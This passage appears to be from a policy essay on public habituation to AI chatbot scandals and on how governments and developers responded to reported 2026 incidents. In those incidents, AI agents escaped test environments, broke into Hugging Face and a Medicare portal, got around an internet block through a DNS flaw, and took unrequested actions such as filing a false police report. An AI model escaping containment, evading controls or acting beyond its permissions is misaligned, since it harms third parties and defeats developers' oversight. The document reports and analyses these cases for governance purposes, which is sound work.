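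Quinnipiac University polls found a larger shift. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), which also reported growing fears about jobs and education. Yet trust in the information AI provides hardly moved. The share who said they could hardly ever trust it rose from 24% to 27%, while the share who trusted it most or almost all of the time fell from 22% to 21% (Quinnipiac University, 2026). If chatbot scandals had caused the rise in expected harm, one would expect doubts about what chatbots tell people to have grown at least as much.

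### Whether people stop using the product

About half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Pew's February 2026 survey found that 24% use them every day.

Some Americans seem to worry about AI and use it anyway, at least among Generation Z adults. Research by Gallup and other organizations found that this group had grown more negative about AI despite adopting it. Overall totals for worry and use don't show this overlap on their own, because if half the country is worried and half uses chatbots, they could be two different halves.

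The figures for the two most notorious chatbots are harder to interpret. Bing passed 100 million daily users within a month of Sydney's threats, and Microsoft said about a third of the people trying the new chatbot version were new to Bing. Some presumably came because of the threats, but Bing had also received weeks of publicity as a new kind of search engine. Its small share of searches at the end of 2023 indicates that few stayed. For Grok, the marketing firm's estimate of 83.5 million monthly users comes from the end of 2025, five months after the Hitler posts. A single estimate can't show whether people left in July and came back or were replaced by new users.

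Even good usage figures would be weak evidence that people had forgiven a developer, because many people use whichever chatbot their employer pays for, and Google put AI Overviews above search results without asking users. Usage matters mainly for its effect on the developer, since a company that keeps its customers through a scandal loses one of its stronger reasons to change.

### How one AI's failure affects trust in others

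A scandal could lower trust in AI systems that had nothing to do with it. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested this with 720 American participants, who read about an invented office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and this harmed its coworkers. In the other, it installed ordinary software and everyone worked as usual. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely the assistant, and chatbots or human assistants in general, were to do various immoral things.

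People who read about the malicious chatbot rated chatbots in general worse than people who read about the harmless one (an average of 3.93 against 2.74, where higher is worse). Reading about one bad human assistant had a similar effect on ratings of human assistants in general (3.49 against 2.67), and the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated AIs in general and humans in general. Misconduct by the AI raised the score for AIs from 2.51 to 3.61, while misconduct by a human barely changed the score for humans, from 4.05 to 4.15. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and suggest that people see AIs as much alike but know from experience how much humans differ. The double standard is in how quickly people change their minds, but participants still expected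 more immoral behavior from humans in general than from AIs.

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) had earlier found a similar effect with ordinary errors. In 13 preregistered studies, a total of 3,724 participants read about a mistake in public services and judged whether it would happen elsewhere. One study was based on a real case in which Arkansas cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Half of the participants read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half read that a person had. They then rated how likely Kentucky's algorithm, or its employee, was to make wrong calculations. The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the employee. The gap was about the same size in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked in technology.

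The gap seems to come from a belief that algorithms are all alike. It nearly vanished when Longoni and colleagues told participants that different states used different contractors and that their algorithms had little in common (4.64 for the algorithm, 4.45 for the person). It also disappeared when a human made the final decision with the algorithm's help. These studies compare a machine's error with a person's rather than with no error, so on their own they can't show how much trust a failure destroys. The harmless version in Manoli and colleagues' study provides that comparison.

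People also generalized less from one company to another than from one algorithm to another. In a further study, Longoni and colleagues described the same error as the fault of an algorithm, a person or a brand. Participants rated the chance that another algorithm would fail at 5.14, compared with 4.21 for another brand. Longoni and colleagues also cite research in which people judged a brand less harshly when an algorithm had caused the harm than when a person had. If people blame "AI" for a chatbot scandal, the company at fault may be judged less harshly while competitors that did nothing wrong lose some trust.

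That would weaken a scandal's power to correct the company that caused it, but it would give rivals a reason to police one another. When researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized xAI in July 2025, their own companies' reputations were arguably at stake too. Every developer would also have a reason to explain how its chatbot differs from the one in the scandal, since roughly that message removed the effect in the experiment.

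These findings suggest that scandals alarm people, at least briefly. But participants answered the questions minutes after reading about a single failure, and Manoli and colleagues recommend testing whether the effect lasts for weeks or months. The failures in Longoni and colleagues' studies also had identifiable victims, such as a woman who lost home care. A rude chatbot with no victims might affect trust less, and the tenth such incident might affect it even less.

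### Habituation to heat, scandals and false alarms

Researchers have measured habituation directly in the case of the weather. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich, Lehner and Baylis (2019) used Twitter posts to see when Americans found a temperature worth mentioning. People judged the weather against recent years rather than the longer historical record, so an unusual temperature became unremarkable after a few years of repetition, even if it would have surprised earlier generations.

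The posts also showed that people still minded the weather they had stopped mentioning, since extreme heat and cold continued to make the tone of their posts more negative. Moore told Kerlin, in *Tweets Tell Scientists How Quickly We Normalize Unusual Weather*, that people "seem to be getting used to changes they'd prefer to avoid". Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* points out that the study did not test whether getting used to unusual weather changed anyone's beliefs about climate change. The researchers worried that if nobody remarks on extreme weather, governments may lose the moments of public alarm in which they can make large policy changes.

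If people respond to chatbots in the same way, they may stop talking about scandals and still be unhappy about them. Silence is more serious with chatbots than with heat waves, though, because everyone feels a heat wave, while most people learn that a chatbot has threatened somebody only because others are talking about it. Once such scandals stop being remarkable, many people will never hear of the next one.

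Political scandals are a closer match. *Scandal Fatigue* (Kumlin and Esaiasson, 2009) combined opinion surveys from 19 Western European countries over three decades. Few elections involved a major scandal in the late 1970s, but 40% to 50% did by the 2000s. Elections with scandals at first left voters less satisfied with democracy, but this effect disappeared as scandals became common.

The published version, *Scandal Fatigue* (2011), attributes most of this apparent habituation to changes in the scandals rather than in the voters. People seem to have reacted to a given type of scandal much as before. Scandals that involved several politicians and parties still hurt satisfaction with democracy, but these had not become much more common, so milder cases made up most of the increase.

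The same thing could happen with AI. If reporters start to cover every absurd answer a search engine gives, the average AI scandal will become more trivial and the average reaction weaker, even if another scandal like Sydney would shock people as much as ever. Researchers who asked people each year about the latest AI scandal could easily mistake this for inoculation.

Research on false alarms gives the most support to the fear that harmless episodes weaken people's response to a dangerous one. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had proved false. But Dow and Cutter's study of the 1996 hurricanes showed that false alarms do not always have this effect.

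The misbehavior in a chatbot scandal is real, so the scandal is a false alarm only for people who were told it predicted a harm that didn't happen. People who heard Sydney described as a sign of imminent catastrophe may discount the next warning, because this one has so far proved wrong. Those who heard only that Bing had been rude to a journalist received no warning to discount. How critics describe an episode might therefore do more than the episode itself to inoculate the public against later warnings, so people worried about AI have a reason to be precise about what a failure does and doesn't predict.

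### How a survey could detect habituation

Habituation means that a person's response to a particular kind of event weakens with repetition. Pew and Gallup measure worry about AI in general, which can combine fears about jobs, schools, privacy, misinformation and misbehaving chatbots. If people become less shocked by rude chatbots but their fear of losing their jobs grows by more, total worry rises even though habituation is occurring. For the same reason, level or falling worry would not prove habituation.

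To separate the two, researchers would have to ask about the same events over time. They could write a short description of a chatbot that threatens a user and another of an AI system that breaks into a company's computers. Every six months, they would show both to a new random sample and ask how serious each event was, whether the developer should withdraw the product, and whether the respondent would keep using it. If the descriptions varied, a change in the type of scandal, like the one in European politics, would look like a change in people. If the respondents stayed the same, they would get used to the questionnaire. A third description, perhaps of a carmaker hiding a fault, would show whether people were becoming harder to shock about everything.

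| General worry about AI | Reaction to the threatening chatbot | Reaction to the break-in | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Steady | Steady | Worry comes from elsewhere, and there is no habituation |
| Rises | Weakens | Steady | People are used to rude chatbots but still alert to worse |
| Rises | Weakens | Weakens | Inoculation, hidden by other worries |
| Steady | Weakens | Steady | Habituation to rude chatbots, with no sign of inoculation |

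A weaker reaction to chatbot insults alone need not be a problem, since people who learn to distinguish an insult from a break-in are arguably better judges of risk. Scandals inoculate people only if they also weaken reactions to serious cases like the break-in. Even then, people might have learned that the serious cases are less dangerous than they had thought, so researchers would also have to ask what respondents know about them.

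An experiment within the survey could test the cause. A randomly chosen half of the respondents would read short accounts of Sydney, Grok and other episodes that ended without recorded casualties before reading about the break-in. If that half took the break-in less seriously than the other half did, harmless episodes would be at least part of the reason. The survey should also measure behavior, for example by letting respondents pay a small sum to avoid the product, because the near-miss experiments suggest that behavior can change while estimates of risk stay the same.

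Such an effect might be small. The gaps in the first studies by Longoni and colleagues were about a third of a standard deviation, which a survey with about 130 people per group has a good chance of detecting. Detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation would require nearly 1,600 people per group, which is feasible for a national polling organization but more than most psychology experiments include.

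Most respondents will already have heard of some of these scandals, so the experiment would measure the effect of being reminded of them, not of having lived through them. The ideal comparison group would be people who had never heard of a misbehaving chatbot, but there are probably few left in the United States. Pew's June 2026 survey is still a usable baseline for general worry, because it ended about two weeks before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

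## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents as a comparison

A survey like that would take years to produce an answer. Meanwhile, the way governments and developers have been responding to the 2026 break-ins allows a rougher comparison.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A month earlier, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and taken some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three organizations during testing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Anthropic's agents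 also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website, according to a New York Times report cited in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026).

None of these accounts records a death, an injury or a large loss. The break-ins resemble the chatbot scandals in that respect, but they drew a much stronger response.

### How long the companies' pauses lasted

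Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters on tasks that could execute code. It then paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release while it tested and strengthened its research environments. In mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". No chatbot scandal is known to have caused a developer similar expense or delay.

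The August repairs were not enough. In September, experimental models got around a block on internet access by exploiting a flaw in DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses. OpenAI announced a second pause on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that training resumed on October 1 and moved to environments without internet access. It put the suspension at 11 days, so the pause must have begun before the announcement. The offline environments are a structural change if OpenAI keeps them, but by December they had been in use for only two months and no outsider had confirmed them.

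The second pause followed milder failures than the first. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes one case in which agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to. If OpenAI's staff had been getting used to such behavior, they would have needed a worse incident to stop training again. But OpenAI also said that it expected to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged. If pauses happen every few months and always end within two weeks, they could become routine repairs, much as edits to Grok's prompt did.

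Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks over the summer. In late September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Both companies' leaders still cited their pauses when they called for stricter rules on November 30, according to Grande's *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (2026). But OpenAI continued to distribute other models, and on December 2 it agreed to offer its GPT-6 models, including Astra, through a coding tool owned by SpaceX and to open Astra to more developers and businesses. OpenAI said the agreement came with better safeguards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

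### What governments had done by December

The first response in the United States was a voluntary White House accord on safety principles, which leading AI companies signed in late September and President Trump called "morally binding". He also said that month that the country would not be "putting on brakes". On October 4 he set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and gave it 120 days, until the beginning of February 2027, to recommend how the government should oversee AI. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its first action was a response to the visa applications, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force ordered AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, but on October 17 its head, Jay Clayton, was still describing mandatory reporting as under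 consideration.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has legal powers that the task force lacks. It confirmed an industry-wide investigation on September 30. Two weeks later it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On October 26 it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By early November it had taken no formal action and set no date for the testimony (Infobae, 2026, *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad*). Anthropic warned prospective investors that the investigation might be expensive and might force it to change how it designs its models.

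The European Commission sent both companies requests for information in October, after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were not enough. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies. The Act exempts some research, and the break-ins happened during internal testing. Bloomberg's sources said in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January, on the theory that the companies had failed to assess the risks of their own research. Fines could reach 3% of a company's annual sales.

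Australia has gone furthest in its plans. In October, a parliamentary committee wrote to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese to recommend placing independent experts inside leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Parliament had set up the committee in August, before the government knew about the Medicare breach, so the breach strengthened an existing inquiry. On November 10, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review by its own agencies. It promised an AI safety regulator that can impose penalties, as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported, and it is considering making it a crime to fail to prevent an AI model from causing harm.

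The recommendation was only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), though some news reports treated it as settled. The legislation is due in 2027, and until then companies can decide whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. The government has not published the full review.

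### What makes an event focus attention

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents reach the top of a government's agenda. He called them *focusing events*. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, and it either does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible. The harm is concentrated in one place or community. The public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time, so officials and companies have no time to settle on a reassuring account first. Birkland also found that an event rarely changes policy unless organized groups are ready to use it.

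Sydney met the condition about timing almost perfectly, since Microsoft and everyone else could read the threats at the same time. The Medicare breach did not, because OpenAI knew about it weeks before the Australian government did, and the government knew before the public. If sudden publicity mattered most, Sydney should have produced the larger response.

The break-ins differed from most chatbot episodes in at least four other ways.

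| Case | Affected party outside the company | Existing law used | Several developers at once | System entered outside computers | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney, 2023 | Individual users | None | No | No | Conversation limits, changes to the model |
| Grok's posts, July 2025 | People it insulted, including foreign politicians | Local speech laws | No | No | New prompt, some content blocked in Turkey |
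| Grok's images, 2025–26 | People in the pictures | Laws on images, data and platforms | No | No | Investigations, EU ban on such systems |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Companies | California lawsuit; EU law disputed | Yes | Yes | Training pauses, FTC and EU inquiries |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | A government agency | None so far | Yes | Yes | Plans for a regulator and new offenses |

The Grok image scandal led to a European ban, although only one developer caused it and its system did not break into anything. A strong response therefore requires neither a group of developers nor a more capable system. The scandal did have identifiable victims, and they could use existing laws.

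The Medicare case suggests that an incident doesn't have to break existing law to prompt new rules, either. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the agent broke no current law and OpenAI is not expected to face consequences. The claim that no law was broken may be too strong, since the police said only that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Still, the apparent gap in the law became an argument for new rules. Existing law may help more with punishing a company than with persuading a government to regulate.

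In both cases, the injured party could demand action. The Australian government was itself the victim, so it did not need a lobby to alert it. Microsoft's insulted users had far less influence. Only two cases support this explanation, and a breach of a government website would probably have had less effect in a year without other AI incidents.

Capability seems to have mattered in a different way. Albanese called the breach's direct consequences minor but said that a similar failure elsewhere might be more serious. In Dillon and Tinsley's terms, he saw it as a vulnerable near miss, which was easy to do because the same agent could have done more damage to a different target. Sydney couldn't carry out its threats, so people had to imagine a more capable system to find it equally alarming.

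The break-ins involved several developers, so it was harder to blame one careless company, as xAI's rivals had done in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic had both had incidents of their own, and afterward their leaders called for a slower pace and stricter rules. They may be sincere, but a reporting rule that also binds competitors burdens a company much less than a pause it takes alone.

### Signs that earlier episodes prepared or dulled the response

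If three years of harmless scandals had made the people responsible for AI systems less alert, they should have been slow to recognize and report something worse. The Medicare breach is the best-documented case, because the Australian parliament received almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them in a timeline.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
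|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an Australian government inbox for security tips | 83 |
| September 11 | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| September 15 | Staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |

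The first gap is mainly a failure of detection, since OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of past runs. The 29 days between the internal record and the email are harder to excuse. OpenAI described its own agent's break-in as a "security vulnerability" that a model had found, and sent the email to an address where members of the public report software flaws. Vaughan's account of NASA would predict such routine handling, but lawyers checking every sentence could also explain the delay. The Australian agency also handled the email as routine, and the warning took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

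Anthropic was also slow to disclose an incident, revealing in October that one of its models had sent the Philadelphia police a false homicide report in July. OpenAI conceded in its technical report on Hugging Face that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Signals look clearer in hindsight, but the admission suggests that people at OpenAI had evidence of unusual behavior before they acted on it.

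None of this connects the delays to chatbot scandals. Staff who see thousands of strange outputs during testing could learn to ignore them even if no chatbot had ever made the news. In their quoted remarks on the break-ins, Albanese and Clayton talked about hacked websites, disclosure and responsibility, and neither mentioned Sydney or Grok. A few remarks cannot show what shaped a person's judgment, so the omission is weak evidence that those scandals had no influence.

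The strong response to the later break-in is evidence against the idea that scandals accustom people to AI misbehavior. A government accustomed to AI scandals would be unlikely to promise a new regulator over a breach that its own prime minister called minor. Earlier break-ins may also have made later ones more alarming. Australia learned about the Medicare breach two months after the Hugging Face attack, when AI agents were already a political issue. If OpenAI had reported the same breach in June, the government might have treated it as just another software flaw.

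The signs that officials in Washington are getting used to AI misbehavior have other explanations. Trump believes that fears about AI are overblown, Condon reported, and he has a strategic reason to say so, because he thinks a slowdown would benefit China. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that logs showed the systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. That makes the agents sound less frightening, but Ferguson used it to argue that the companies are responsible for the damage.

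### Which incidents companies must report

Reporting rules like those for airlines are one way to make responses depend less on alarm. The Medicare breach became public late partly because OpenAI had no duty to report it in Australia. The main AI laws already require some reports, but Sidhu and colleagues show that the laws' definitions focus on harm that has already happened.

The EU's AI Act requires reports of a "serious incident". An AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

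- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The deadline is two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 in other cases. These deadlines apply to high-risk systems, such as some used by employers or the police. A general chatbot would more likely fall under the Act's separate duty for makers of the most capable general-purpose models. Near misses do not count under the definition.

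California's SB 53 requires AI developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first two are theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and loss of control over a model, but these count only if someone dies or is injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

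New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adopts California's definition. An earlier version would have tied reporting to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Legislators thus moved toward covering near misses, but only one kind.

The next table applies these definitions to new versions of past cases. The answers are interpretations that no court or regulator has confirmed.

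| New incident | EU AI Act | California and New York | Australia's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot threatens users, as Sydney did | No, unless someone's health suffers seriously | No | Possibly, as "misaligned behaviour" |
| A chatbot praises Hitler, as Grok did | Arguable, if the posts breach rights protected by EU law | No | Possibly |
| A chatbot undresses real people in photographs | Probably, for the same reason | No | Unclear, because the system may be working as designed |
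| An agent breaks into a website and does little damage | Only if it breaches such rights | Only if it deceived its developer and raised catastrophic risk | Yes |

Even the break-ins that alarmed governments in 2026 fit these laws poorly. An agent that hacks a portal, reads some files and leaves may have caused none of the harms on the European list. The September escape through DNS comes closer to California's fourth category, because the models got around a control. But for it to qualify, OpenAI would have had to decide that the models had used deception and that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

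Australia's proposal is broader because it names misaligned behavior as well as hacking. It could cover a chatbot that threatens its users, depending on how the government defines misaligned behavior. Companies that report on time are expected to get some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics. This would resemble the protection airline staff have and partly address Argyris's worry about punishment.

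*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries using data up to the end of August 2026. It found that fewer than 30% of them, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

A duty to report also works only if developers notice the failure. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Deepa Gupta's complaint about Sydney was such a report. If a user posted the same complaint today, a company would not have to pass it on under either the European definition or the American ones.
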